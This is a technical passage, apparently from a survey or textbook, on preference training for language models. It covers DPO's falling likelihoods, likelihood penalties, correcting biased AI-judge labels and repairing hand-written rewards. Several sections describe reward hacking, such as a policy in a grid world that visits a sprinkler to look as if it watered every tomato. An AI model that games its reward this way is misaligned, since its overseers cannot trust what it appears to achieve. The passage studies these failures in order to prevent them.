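Here c is the step size times βσ(−βh), the strength of the DPO update. The inner product g_w·g_l is large when the same changes to the parameters would raise both answers. Because it appears in both lines, neither probability can change independently of the other, an effect that Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. The preferred answer becomes more likely only if the inner product is below ‖g_w‖², and the rejected answer becomes less likely only if it is below ‖g_l‖². With c = 0.1, the possible outcomes look like this:

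| Outcome | ‖g_w‖² | ‖g_l‖² | g_w·g_l | Change in log π(y_w) | Change in log π(y_l) | Change in h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred rises, rejected falls | 4 | 9 | 2 | +0.2 | −0.7 | +0.9 |
| Both fall | 4 | 9 | 5 | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| Both rise | 9 | 4 | 5 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 |

The gap widens in all three rows, because its change is c‖g_w − g_l‖², which cannot be negative, so the loss improves each time. When both probabilities fall, the preferred answer's drops by 10 per cent and the rejected answer's by 33 per cent. When both rise, the rejected answer becomes 11 per cent more likely, which is a serious failure if people rejected it for being dangerous.

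Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected answer often has the larger gradient, so the more common failure is for both answers to become less likely. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on pairs of Reddit summaries, with β = 0.1 and one pass through the data, and tracked the log-probabilities on held-out pairs. Under DPO, both log-probabilities fell, but the rejected answer's fell further. SPPO, which gives each answer its own target instead of setting one for the gap between them, raised the preferred answer's log-probability and lowered the rejected one's. Four losses that explicitly support the preferred answer's probability all raised it. The researchers didn't test which policy wrote better summaries.

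### Why shared words matter

The inner product tends to be large when two answers share many words. Yuan and colleagues analysed pairs of answers that differ by one token in the middle. At that token, the update raises the probability of the preferred choice and lowers that of the rejected one. At the identical tokens that follow, it lowers their probabilities in the preferred answer if the model assigns them higher probabilities after the preferred choice than after the rejected one.

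This happens because the gradient on a token's score is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so less likely tokens get a larger push. Suppose "sentiment" has a probability of 0.9 after "positive" and 0.6 after "negative". The preferred answer pushes the token up with a strength of 0.1, while the rejected answer pushes it down with a strength of 0.4. The two contexts are so similar that much of the downward push carries over to the preferred answer.

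Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, to label the sentiment of short messages. When the answers were single words, the preferred one became more likely. When both answers continued with the same words, the preferred answer's probability fell, and fell more when the shared ending was longer. However, the measured inner products stayed within the limits that should have allowed that probability to rise. They suspect that the first-order approximation was too loose. The condition explains how both probabilities can fall, but does not reliably predict when they will.

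### Where the lost probability goes

Razin and colleagues found the same problem with one-token answers. They trained three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one prompt at a time, and the preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every run. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

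Yuan and colleagues proved that the preferred token's probability must rise in a one-token task, but their proof assumes a simplified model in which only the last layer learns. In a full model, training also changes the hidden state, the internal vector that the last layer uses to compute each token's score. A token's score is the inner product of the hidden state and that token's output vector. DPO moves the hidden state along the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' output vectors, which may raise a third token's score more than either of theirs.

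Suppose the output vectors are (−2, 1) for "No", (−3, 0) for "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes". "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1). Moving the hidden state by (1, 1) changes the score of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −3 and of "Yes" by +3. The gap between the labelled tokens, "No" and "Never", widens by 2, as the loss requires, but the opposite answer, "Yes", gains the most. Subtracting the vectors of two similar tokens removes most of what they share, which here is the refusal.

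The same thing happened with full-length answers. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and trained them with DPO to refuse more. They sampled two answers per request from each model and marked refusals as preferred over compliance, but in over 70 per cent of pairs both answers were refusals. Training reduced the refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama 3 8B and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for a smaller Gemma model. Refusing was the only goal, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

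To find the pairs responsible, they add up the hidden states over each answer's tokens, giving H_w and H_l, and compute

score = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖²

This score makes the same comparison as Yuan and colleagues' condition, but with hidden states instead of gradients, and it needs only one pass of the model over the data. On UltraFeedback, preferred answers lost more probability in groups of pairs with higher scores. The number of edits between two answers did not predict this drop. Shared wording is therefore only part of the cause, since answers with different wording can have similar hidden states.

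### DPO with a likelihood term

The common form of the remedy adds the preferred answer's negative log-likelihood, usually divided by its length:

loss = −log σ(βh) − (α/|y_w|) log π(y_w)

The added term makes the push on the preferred answer stronger than the push on the rejected one. If a is the ratio between the two, the one-step changes become

change in log π(y_w) = c (a‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)

change in log π(y_l) = c (a g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

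Plain DPO has a = 1. In the row of the table where both answers fell, the preferred answer rises when a is above 1.25, and the rejected answer falls when a is below 1.8. At a = 1.5, the preferred answer changes by +0.1 and the rejected answer by −0.15. At a = 2, the changes are +0.3 and +0.1, so too much weight on the likelihood term makes the rejected answer more likely as well. Yuan and colleagues suggest scaling both gradients to the same length, which gives a = 1.5 here and always keeps a within the range where the preferred answer rises and the rejected answer falls.

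With a fixed α, the ratio a changes during training because the DPO push fades as the gap widens, while the likelihood push does not. For a 200-token answer with α = 1 and β = 0.1, a is 1.1 at the start, 1.4 when βh reaches 2, and 2.1 when βh reaches 3. If the gradients stayed as they are in the example, the likelihood term would be too weak at first and too strong by the end.

The clearest gain comes from Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, who trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and a program paired solutions that reached the known result with solutions that did not. They used α = 1, chosen from four values between 0.25 and 2. After one round of training, accuracy on new problems was:

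| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| Imitating the preferred solutions | 65.2 |
| DPO | 61.8 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 60.3 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1 |
| Imitation, then DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1 |

Plain DPO made the preferred solutions less likely, and the drop was larger when the model had first been trained to imitate them. Adding the likelihood term made them more likely. Imitation alone raised the probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the preferred ones, as the formula predicts when the inner product is positive and no term lowers the rejected answer's probability. Training therefore required both parts of the loss at the same time.

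Pang and colleagues then used each trained model to write new solutions and trained again. Accuracy rose to 78.0, 81.1 and 81.6 per cent over three more rounds. Training for a single round on twice as many pairs reached only 74.8 per cent, so new solutions from the improved model helped more than extra ones from the original.

In the refusal experiment, adding a likelihood term prevented the drop, but filtering the preference pairs worked better. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected similarity scores, and plain DPO on those pairs raised refusal rates more than adding the likelihood term did on the full set. Keeping up to 15 per cent gave similar results. The filter removed mostly pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers, which contain little information about whether to refuse.

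The likelihood term has since become a standard option. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a weight of 0.2 in Meta's DPO training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to add the DPO and supervised losses in TRL, an open training library, with a weight of 1.0 each. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) credits the term with improving mathematical reasoning.

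More recent experiments have tested similar terms in other parts of training. ChARM used a text-prediction loss in its reward model in 2025, and ARMOR added reference answers to reinforcement learning in 2026. Neither experiment tests the DPO likelihood term on its own, so how much it helps current models is uncertain. Lambert observes that developers drop many regularisers other than the KL penalty from the next model in a series, because they often add them to stabilise an experimental set-up that they can later simplify.

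### A penalty that switches off

DPO-Positive, a method by Pal and colleagues, acts only when the preferred answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model. Yuan and colleagues write its loss in a form equivalent to

loss = −log σ(βh − λ max(0, log[π_ref(y_w)/π(y_w)]))

Suppose the preferred answer has fallen to half its reference probability and the rejected answer to an eighth of its own. Then h is 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the plain DPO loss is 0.63, slightly lower than the 0.69 at the start. With λ = 1, the penalty subtracts 0.69 inside the brackets and the loss rises to 1.01, so the policy can no longer lower the loss by letting both answers fall in this way. If the preferred answer had doubled in probability instead, the penalty would be zero and the loss would equal the plain DPO loss.

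Yuan and colleagues set λ to 50 in their summarisation runs. At that value, a 2 per cent fall in the preferred answer's probability subtracts 1.0 inside the brackets, so the penalty works almost as a floor on that probability. The preferred answers' log-probability rose consistently. They used a weight of 1 for the ordinary likelihood terms in the same comparison.

A likelihood term and DPO-Positive suit different kinds of data. The likelihood term keeps raising the preferred answer's probability even after it has risen far above its starting value, so it can teach the policy to write answers it rarely produced. DPO-Positive only discourages that probability from falling below the reference model's. If the reference probability was tiny, restoring it does little to make the policy write the answer.

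### Ordinary text during reinforcement learning

Ouyang and colleagues also added a likelihood term to reinforcement learning when they trained InstructGPT, but they applied it to ordinary documents instead of preferred answers. They set its weight γ to 27.8 and the KL penalty strength β to 0.02. Training used eight documents for every answer the policy generated, or about two million documents for 256,000 answers. For each minibatch, they computed the reinforcement learning gradient and the likelihood term's gradient one after the other and added them.

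With this term, the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. It still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on two reading comprehension tests, DROP and SQuAD.

Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well than adding the text term. Increasing β lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD, whereas one value of γ restored both with little loss of reward. Using GPT-3 itself as the reference model for the KL penalty made little difference. The penalty probably worked less well because it measures drift on answers to users' prompts, while the lost skills depend on other kinds of text, which the text term trains the model on directly.

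### Imitation as protection against wrong rewards

The likelihood term looks like a practical fix, but Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive it from a worst-case problem. Labels on a few answers leave many reward models possible, and these can disagree widely about answers that nobody compared. Ordinary training picks one reward model and finds the policy that scores best under it. Liu and colleagues instead look for a policy that does well under the least favourable reward model that still fits the labels:

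max over π, min over r of { η E[r(y) − r(y_b) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L(r) }

L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss on the labelled pairs, y_b is an answer from a chosen baseline, and η sets how much the adversary may worsen the fit to the labels to lower the policy's score. The baseline is necessary because comparisons determine only differences in reward.

Suppose the only label in the data ranks answer A above answer B, and a third answer C is unlabelled. A reward model fits the data equally well whether it gives C a reward of 0 or 3. A policy trained on the model that gives C a reward of 3 would produce C often. In the worst-case problem, the adversary responds to such a policy by choosing the model that gives C a reward of 0, so the policy gains nothing by moving probability to C. Plain DPO lacks this protection because its loss on this label is lowest whenever B has zero probability, even if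 A and C have 0.5 each.

Under suitable conditions, the maximum and minimum can change places without changing the solution. For a fixed reward, the best policy then achieves E[r(y)] − β KL = β log Z, as in ordinary KL-penalised training. That leaves

min over r of { η E[β log Z − r(y_b)] + L(r) }

Substituting DPO's expression for the reward, r(y_b) = β log[π(y_b)/π_ref(y_b)] + β log Z, cancels Z. The reference probability is a constant, so the remaining loss is

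loss = −log σ(βh) − ηβ log π(y_b)

If the baseline answers are the preferred answers in the dataset, the adversarial objective is DPO with a likelihood term. The likelihood term therefore replaces the adversarial search through reward models during training. Changing β in plain DPO only rescales the gradient from each pair, whereas the likelihood term also changes its direction.

The guarantee depends on how well the labelled pairs cover the comparison policy, the policy against which the result is judged. The coverage coefficient κ relates two errors of a reward model: its error on the average reward difference between the comparison policy and the baseline, and its root-mean-square error on the reward differences between labelled answers. κ is the largest ratio of the first error to the second that any reward model can have. If κ is 2 and a reward model's error on the labelled pairs is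 0.1, its error on the comparison policy is at most 0.2. κ can be infinite if the comparison policy favours answers that the labels give no information about.

With suitable η and β, the average true reward of the trained policy falls short of the comparison policy's by at most

[√6 (1 + e^R)² (κ² + 1) ι + 4 KL(π ‖ π_ref)] / (4√N)

with high probability. In this bound π is the comparison policy, N is the number of comparisons, R is the largest possible reward and ι grows slowly with the variety of reward models under consideration. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the bound. The dataset doesn't have to cover every answer, only those of a good policy, which is much easier to achieve.

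The bound is too loose for deciding how many labels to collect. If rewards lie between 0 and 5, κ and ι both equal 1, and the KL term is left out, the bound drops below 5, the largest possible shortfall, only after about 30 million comparisons. It also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the true reward is among the reward models considered, and that training finds the exact solution. Exchanging the maximum and minimum requires a further condition, which linear reward models satisfy but a neural network of fixed size may not. If the labels do not cover the best policy, the theorem does not guarantee a result close to that policy.

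Liu and colleagues tested the loss on two models of about 7 billion parameters, with η = 0.005. The preferred answers ended training with notably higher probabilities than under DPO. GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to DPO's 56 and 54 per cent of the time. With 150 prompts in each test, the standard error is about 4 points, so neither result clearly differs from an even split. MT-bench scores rose from 7.28 to 7.38 and from 7.69 to 7.92. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate rose by 2.1 points for one model and 0.2 for the other.

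These gains are far smaller than the 11 points on GSM8K. The preferred answers may explain part of the difference, since a program had confirmed the results of the mathematics solutions, while those in general dialogue were only better than one alternative.

### What the policy copies

A preference label ranks two answers without showing that either is good. If both contain the same false claim, DPO's comparison does little to make that claim more likely, but a likelihood term trains the policy to write it. A flipped label is worse, because the term then directly raises the probability of the inferior answer. In some of the pairs in Razin and colleagues' data, both answers complied with an unsafe request, so a likelihood term on those pairs would train the policy to comply.

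Yuan and colleagues argue that training should raise the probability of preferred answers when a stronger model or a skilled person wrote them. This is less clear when both the preferred and rejected answers came from a model still in training, as in the original form of RLHF, because a better answer than either may exist.

The term trains the policy to copy faults in the preferred answers in proportion to how often they occur. Lambert shows that minimising the negative log-likelihood over a dataset is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence from the data's distribution to the policy, so the loss is lowest when the policy reproduces that distribution. If a fifth of the preferred answers to some prompt end with needless padding, a policy that fits them perfectly will pad a fifth of its answers to that prompt. GSM8K solutions with the right result can still contain faulty steps,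 because the program that chose them checked only the result.

Heavy imitation can also damage skills outside the training data. Lambert describes experiments in which Chu and colleagues changed the form of the directions in a navigation task between training and testing. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step on the changed task from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent, while supervised training reduced it to 1.3 per cent. A small likelihood term beside a preference loss should do much less harm than supervised training alone, but the result supports keeping its weight low. DPO-Positive also limits imitation, because its penalty disappears once the preferred answer returns to its reference probability.

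## Correcting an abundant proxy with a few human labels

AI judges can label preference pairs in bulk, so a training set may contain a few hundred human labels and tens of thousands from a model. If the judge systematically favours longer answers, for example, a margin or likelihood term makes the policy fit that preference too. The human labels are too few to train on alone, but they can show where the judge goes wrong. Developers can then correct the loss or the reward, or decide which pairs people should label next.

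### Why pooling fails

The simplest approach is to pool all the labels in one dataset. With n human labels and N AI labels, the human labels carry a weight of n/(n + N) in the average loss. Suppose there are 500 human labels and 50,000 AI labels, all on pairs of one long and one short answer. People prefer the long answer 40 per cent of the time, and the AI judge prefers it 60 per cent of the time. In the pooled data, the long answer wins 59.8 per cent of comparisons.

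The average DPO loss is lowest where σ(βh) equals the share of labels that prefer the long answer, with h positive when training favours that answer. At β = 0.1, pooled training settles at h = 4.0, while the human labels alone would give −4.1. Adding AI labels makes the estimate of the judge's 60 per cent more precise but does not reduce its 20-point error relative to the human labels. Giving the human labels half the total weight would lower the pooled share only to 50 per cent.

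Pooling does less harm when the judge's mistakes are random, because random mistakes move the share of labels favouring a response towards 50 per cent but not past it. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that DPO on the pooled data beat DPO on the human labels alone when the AI labels were correct apart from random flips. They also trained a reward model with labels from a small model that had its own stylistic preferences and agreed with people on 66 per cent of pairs. Pooling these labels with the human ones gave 64 per cent accuracy, compared with 66 per cent for the human labels alone.

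### Subtracting the judge's measured error

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, propose debiased DPO, which trains on the AI labels and subtracts an estimate of the error they cause. The judge also labels the pairs that people have labelled, so each of those pairs has two labels. The loss is

loss = average DPO loss on the AI-labelled pairs − average of w × (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label) on the human-labelled pairs

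The weight w is needed when the two sets of answers come from different models. It is the same kind of product that Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama used to reweight old labels, but it compares each answer's probability in the AI-labelled source with its probability in the human-labelled source. Since these probabilities may be unknown, Xia and colleagues estimate w with a classifier trained to distinguish pairs from the two sources.

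The bracket is zero whenever the judge and the person agree. When they disagree, the two losses differ by exactly βh in size, because log σ(βh) − log σ(−βh) = βh. The correction therefore comes entirely from disagreements, each of which pushes the gap towards the person's choice. With w = 1, and averaged over many similar pairs, the corrected loss is ordinary DPO with the judge's share replaced by

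corrected share = AI share − average of (AI label − human label)

where a label is 1 if it favours the long answer and 0 if it favours the short one.

Suppose that in every 100 pairs, the judge and the person both choose the long answer in 38, only the judge chooses it in 22, only the person chooses it in 2, and both choose the short answer in 38. The average difference between the judge's and the person's labels is 0.22 − 0.02 = 0.20. Subtracting this from the judge's share of 0.60 gives 0.40, which is the share of pairs in which the person chose the long answer.

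In practice the 0.20 is an estimate from n pairs. It is unbiased for any n, but its variance is (0.24 − 0.20²)/n, or 0.20/n. The AI share adds 0.24/50,000, which is negligible. An estimate of the share from human labels alone would have a variance of 0.24/n. The table gives the bias and standard error in percentage points.

| Human labels | Bias, pooled | Bias, corrected | Standard error, corrected | Standard error, human labels alone |
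|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 19.8 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 | 21.9 |

With 20 human labels, the range within one standard error of the true share is 30 to 50 per cent, which at β = 0.1 corresponds to a gap between −8.5 and 0. With five labels, the corrected share is typically as far from the true share as the uncorrected one. In about 7 per cent of five-label samples, the corrected share is zero or negative, so no finite gap minimises the loss.

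The 50,000 AI labels reduce the variance by only a sixth. The variance of the correction is the disagreement rate minus the squared bias, divided by n, so a judge has to agree with people on individual pairs to be useful. If the judge had no bias and disagreed on 10 per cent of pairs, the variance would be 0.10/n. If it kept its 20-point bias but disagreed on 40 per cent of pairs, the variance would be 0.36/n, and the developer would get a better estimate from the human labels alone.

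Xia and colleagues prove a bound on the reward lost through these errors. The first term shrinks as the number of AI labels grows. The second depends on the disagreement rate divided by the number of human labels, so a judge that disagrees a quarter as often needs a quarter as many human labels for the same bound. The third comes from errors in w and vanishes if both sets of answers are known to come from the same model. All three terms are proportional to 1/β, so each error adds more to the bound when the KL penalty is weak.

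The theorem also assumes bounded rewards, which matters more here than in ordinary DPO. DPO's gradient on a pair shrinks as the reward gap widens, but the gradient from a pair where the human and proxy labels disagree stays constant. A policy that can treat the human-labelled pairs differently from the rest could therefore keep lowering the corrected loss by widening the gaps on those few pairs.

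### How much the correction recovers

For their summarisation test, Xia and colleagues adjusted a judge with 1.7 billion parameters to favour longer summaries. It agreed on 63 per cent of pairs with the trusted labels, which came from Claude Haiku 5.5 rather than people. They varied what share of the 14,764 prompts had trusted labels and measured how often the policy's summaries beat the dataset's reference summaries. Haiku judged the results, and so did GPT-6 Luna, which had played no part in training. The table gives win rates in per cent, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points.

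| Prompts with trusted labels | Pooled DPO, Haiku | Debiased DPO, Haiku | Pooled DPO, GPT-6 Luna | Debiased DPO, GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (about 740) | 67.1 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| 10% (about 1,480) | 67.9 | 73.4 | 70.3 | 72.5 |
| 20% (about 2,950) | 71.8 | 74.6 | 71.9 | 74.1 |
| 30% (about 4,430) | 72.5 | 76.3 | 72.9 | 74.8 |

Training on trusted labels throughout gave a win rate of 81.6 per cent with Haiku as judge, so the correction closed between a sixth and two fifths of the gap. The gains were smaller with GPT-6 Luna as judge, and at 5 per cent they were within the margin of error. Setting w to 1 lowered the Haiku win rate at 20 per cent by only 0.6 points, so the reweighting contributed little. On dialogue, where the judge favoured answers to which it assigned a high probability, debiased DPO raised the Haiku win rate from 57.0 to 59.7 per cent, with a margin of error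 of 1.9 points. These comparisons show that correcting is better than pooling. It is unclear how much the AI labels added, because the comparisons don't include a policy trained on the few trusted labels alone.

Xia and colleagues also correct the objective behind IPO, the probability that the policy's answer beats the reference model's. The policy generates new answers during training and the judge compares them. The weights on the human-labelled pairs now depend on the current policy and can become extreme as it drifts, so the program clips them to between 0.8 and 1.25. Clipping limits the variance but reintroduces some of the judge's bias. On summarisation, the method raised the win rate from 65.6 to 69.8 per cent with Haiku as judge, while with GPT-6 Luna the rate went from 67.7 to 67.0 per cent.

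Adding another term that directly rewards agreement with the trusted labels gave 75.8 and 72.2 per cent. But this term doubles the weight on winning and leaves the KL penalty unchanged, which Xia and colleagues note is the same as halving β. Some of the improvement may therefore come from weaker regularisation.

### Accepting some bias to reduce noise

Frankel and colleagues start from the noise in the corrected loss. Each training step can use three gradients: one from the human labels, one from the judge's labels on the same small batch, and one from the judge's labels on a large batch. ABC-Align combines them with two adjustable weights:

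update = a × (human labels, small batch) + b × (AI labels, large batch) + (1 − a − b) × (AI labels, small batch)

Several simpler methods correspond to fixed choices of a and b. PP-SSL, an earlier method by Shoham and colleagues, adjusts only b.

| Method | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1 | 0 |
| AI labels only | 0 | 1 |
| Pooling | n/(n + N) | N/(n + N) |
| Full residual correction | 1 | 1 |
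| PP-SSL | 1 | adjusted during training |
| ABC-Align | adjusted during training | adjusted during training |

The two AI-label gradients have the same average, so shifting weight between them changes only the noise. The bias is (1 − a)B, where B is the difference between the average AI-label gradient and the average human-label gradient. The expected squared error of an update is

(1 − a)²B² + [(1 − a − b)²σ_f² + a²σ² + 2a(1 − a − b)C]/n + b²σ_f²/N

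where σ² is the variance of the human-label gradients, σ_f² that of the AI-label gradients, and C their covariance on the same pair. With a fixed at 1 there is no bias, but even with unlimited AI labels the error cannot fall below S/n, where S = σ² − C²/σ_f². If ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of gradient, S equals (1 − ρ²)σ². Allowing some bias moves the best a to B²/(B² + S/n) and lowers the error to a × S/n.

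The long-answer example illustrates this calculation for a single number. Both variances are 0.24, the covariance is 0.14 and S is 0.158. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points, ignoring the tiny contribution from the 50,000 AI labels.

| Human labels | Full correction | Best choice with a = 1 | Best a | Error at the best a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.99 | 1.8 |
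| 100 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.96 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 8.9 | 0.83 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 0.56 | 13.3 |

For a judge with a 20-point bias, trading bias for variance hardly helps above a hundred labels. However, n in the formula is the number of human labels in one batch, often a few dozen, so the trade can still reduce the error of each step when the whole dataset is larger. But noise from different steps partly cancels over a training run, while bias does not. The value of a that minimises the error at each step may therefore still leave the final model too close to the judge. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge this lasting bias and describe a variant that removes it gradually.

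Nobody knows B or the variances in advance, so the program adjusts a and b during training. PP-SSL chooses b to make the update as short as possible because, when a is fixed, an update that is shorter on average is also less noisy. This rule fails when a can change, because bias can also shorten the update. ABC-Align subtracts an estimate of this effect. It splits the human-labelled batch in half and multiplies gradients from different halves, so that their noise is independent.

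Frankel and colleagues tested the method on a reward model with 3 billion parameters, training only its output layer. They used a public dataset of about 80,000 pairs, kept the original labels on 5 per cent of it (roughly 3,900 trusted labels), and took the rest from four weaker models. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Source of the AI labels | Agreement with people (%) | Human labels only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
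|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B reward model | 82 | 66 | 71 | 72 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B reward model | 74 | 66 | 68 | 71 | 78 |
| GPT-2 Large reward model | 66 | 66 | 64 | 70 | 73 |
| Untrained output layer | 50 | 66 | 55 | 66 | 71 |

ABC-Align did best in every row, but the theory doesn't explain all of its lead. The labels in the last row agreed with people no more often than chance, yet the method gained five points over the human labels alone. That gain seems more likely to come from a side effect on the optimisation, such as keeping the scores from fitting the few human labels too closely, than from information about people's preferences. The second-best judge also produced a better reward model than the best judge did.

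The DPO experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on UltraFeedback, using randomly flipped labels in place of a judge's. With about 2,900 trusted labels, ABC-Align ranked 72 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, against 69 for PP-SSL, 67 for pooling both sets of labels and 64 for the trusted labels alone. Training on trusted labels alone reached 68 per cent with six times as many of them. These figures measure how well the policy ranks existing answers. In DPO experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, ranking accuracy had almost no relation to the quality of the answers a policy wrote.

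A test on school mathematics avoids that problem by checking the policy's own solutions. A program checked the answers to some of the problems, and a noisy reward model scored the others. The policy trained with ABC-Align solved 72.1 per cent of new problems when the program checked 5 per cent of problems, and 75.2 per cent when it checked 30 per cent. PP-SSL scored 1.5 to 2 points lower.

### Repairing the reward itself

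The proxy may also be a reward function that an engineer has written by hand, as is common in control tasks. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written function and train a network g to correct it:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g

They fit g to human preferences between pairs of runs (complete sequences of states and actions) with the Bradley–Terry loss and two penalties:

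loss = preference loss + λ₁ × average of [g(preferred)² + g(rejected)²] where the proxy ranks the pair correctly + λ₂ × average of g(preferred)² where it ranks the pair wrongly

The first penalty keeps g near zero where the proxy already ranks a pair as people do. The second penalises changes to the preferred run's reward where the proxy ranks a pair wrongly. Suppose the proxy gives the preferred run a reward of 4 and the rejected run 10. To put the preferred run one point ahead, g could add 7 to its reward or subtract 7 from the rejected run's. Adding incurs a penalty of 49λ₂ and subtracting incurs none, so training lowers the rejected run's reward. This suits proxies that reward bad behaviour too highly, which the researchers believe is the problem in most known cases of reward hacking. They set both weights to 10 divided by the number of correctly ranked pairs, so the penalties weaken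 as more pairs are ranked correctly, and g can eventually make other kinds of correction.

Each round trains a policy on the current repaired reward, compares its runs with those of a reference policy, and updates g. The method uses the reference policy only for contrast, and it still matched or beat its competitors when that policy was random. With a KL penalty, a poor reference policy holds the trained policy back.

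All four tests used control tasks rather than language models: setting pandemic lockdowns, dosing insulin, merging cars onto a motorway, and watering tomatoes in a small grid world. The simulated labels followed the true reward, with some randomness. Each round used 361 labels for the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for lockdowns. The competing methods included learning a reward from preferences alone, learning g without the penalties, and optimising the original proxy while staying near the reference policy. After two rounds, the repaired reward gave clearly better policies than every competitor on three tasks and matched the best on traffic. By the end, it matched or beat all of them on every task, averaged over three runs.

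The tomato task shows why the comparisons with the reference policy and the penalties both matter. Its proxy also rewards visiting a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered. A competing method compared only runs from its own policy. Those runs all headed for the sprinkler, so the method learned to value the tomatoes along that route and never explored the rest of the grid. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added comparisons with the reference policy but left out the penalties, training gave too much reward to whatever the reference policy did, and the new policy copied it. With the penalties, g mainly lowered the reward for the sprinkler, so the reward for the other tomatoes stayed high enough for the policy to explore them.

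### Choosing which pairs people label

Debiased DPO and ABC-Align take the human-labelled pairs as given. A developer who can choose them might get more from each label. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, send people the prompts on which the reward model and the starting policy disagree most. They sample several answers to a prompt and compute a conflict score for each:

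conflict = |(r − mean r)/sd r − (log π − mean log π)/sd log π|

The means and standard deviations (sd) are taken over the answers to that prompt. In the earlier example with a dull, a good and a padded answer, the reference model's probabilities were 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and the proxy rewards were 0, 1 and 3. The conflict scores are 2.2, 0.4 and 2.6, so the padded answer has the highest conflict. A second measure compares the rankings by probability and by reward, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones, and here it is −1. The method selects prompts with low ranking agreement and an average conflict above a threshold, collects labels on their answers, retrains the reward model and then trains the policy.

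To test this on safety, Liu and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter policy and a smaller reward model on mostly different categories of harm, so that each had gaps. For helpfulness, they trained the two models on largely separate parts of one dataset. A stronger reward model supplied the new labels and scored the final policies. The table shows average scores at the strictest conflict threshold for each task.

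| Training | Safety task (lower is safer) | Helpfulness task (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model, no new labels | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Answers filtered by the original reward model | 2.84 | −1.02 |
| New labels on random pairs | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| New labels on high-conflict pairs | −2.90 | 3.36 |

The random sample was the same size as the high-conflict one, so choosing pairs by conflict did help. Liu and colleagues also note that a stricter threshold selected fewer pairs but still gave better policies. On the safety task, the score improved from 1.59 to −2.90 (lower is better) as the threshold rose from 1.4 to 1.6. But the matching random samples, which also shrank, improved too, from 2.27 to −0.64, so something other than the choice of pairs must explain part of the improvement. The experiments also set no limit on the number of labels, so they give little evidence of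 how well the method works with only a few hundred.

A high conflict score can mean that the reward model has information the policy lacks, or that both are unreliable. People have to label the pair to find out which. A low score doesn't guarantee that the two are right. If the policy already pads its answers and the reward model scores padding highly, they agree and nobody checks the pair. Liu and colleagues regard agreement as low-risk because they assume a strong starting policy.

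Labels collected this way are also poorly suited to residual correction. If people label only pairs that the proxy is likely to get wrong, the average disagreement on those pairs overstates the proxy's error in the rest of the data. Weights can correct for uneven sampling, but not when some kinds of pair had no chance of being selected. A developer who wants to use both methods needs some labels on randomly chosen pairs.

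### Spreading a few labels with the model's activations

When no suitable judge exists, a few human labels can be used to make one. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, have in mind groups whose preferences differ from those that commercial models learned. They run each labelled answer through a language model and record its activations, the internal numbers that the model computes on the way to its output, from layers near the middle. On these numbers they train a linear probe, a very simple classifier that outputs

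f(y) = σ(W × activations + b)

where W and b are learned. The probe then labels a large set of unlabelled pairs by preferring whichever answer has the higher f, and the policy trains on these labels in the usual way.

With 500 human labels, the probe was right on 57 to 62 per cent of pairs in a set of helpful and harmless dialogues, where human annotators agreed with one another on about 63 per cent. On Nectar, another preference dataset, it was about 75 per cent accurate. Small models that judged the pairs directly scored close to chance, even though their activations contained a usable signal. But a 14-billion-parameter model judging Nectar reached 90 per cent, so the probe is mainly useful where direct judgement fails.

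Galatolo and Beloucif used DPO to train policies on either up to 50,000 labels from a probe or the 500 human labels used to train that probe. To compare them, another language model judged the policies' answers to 500 dialogue prompts.

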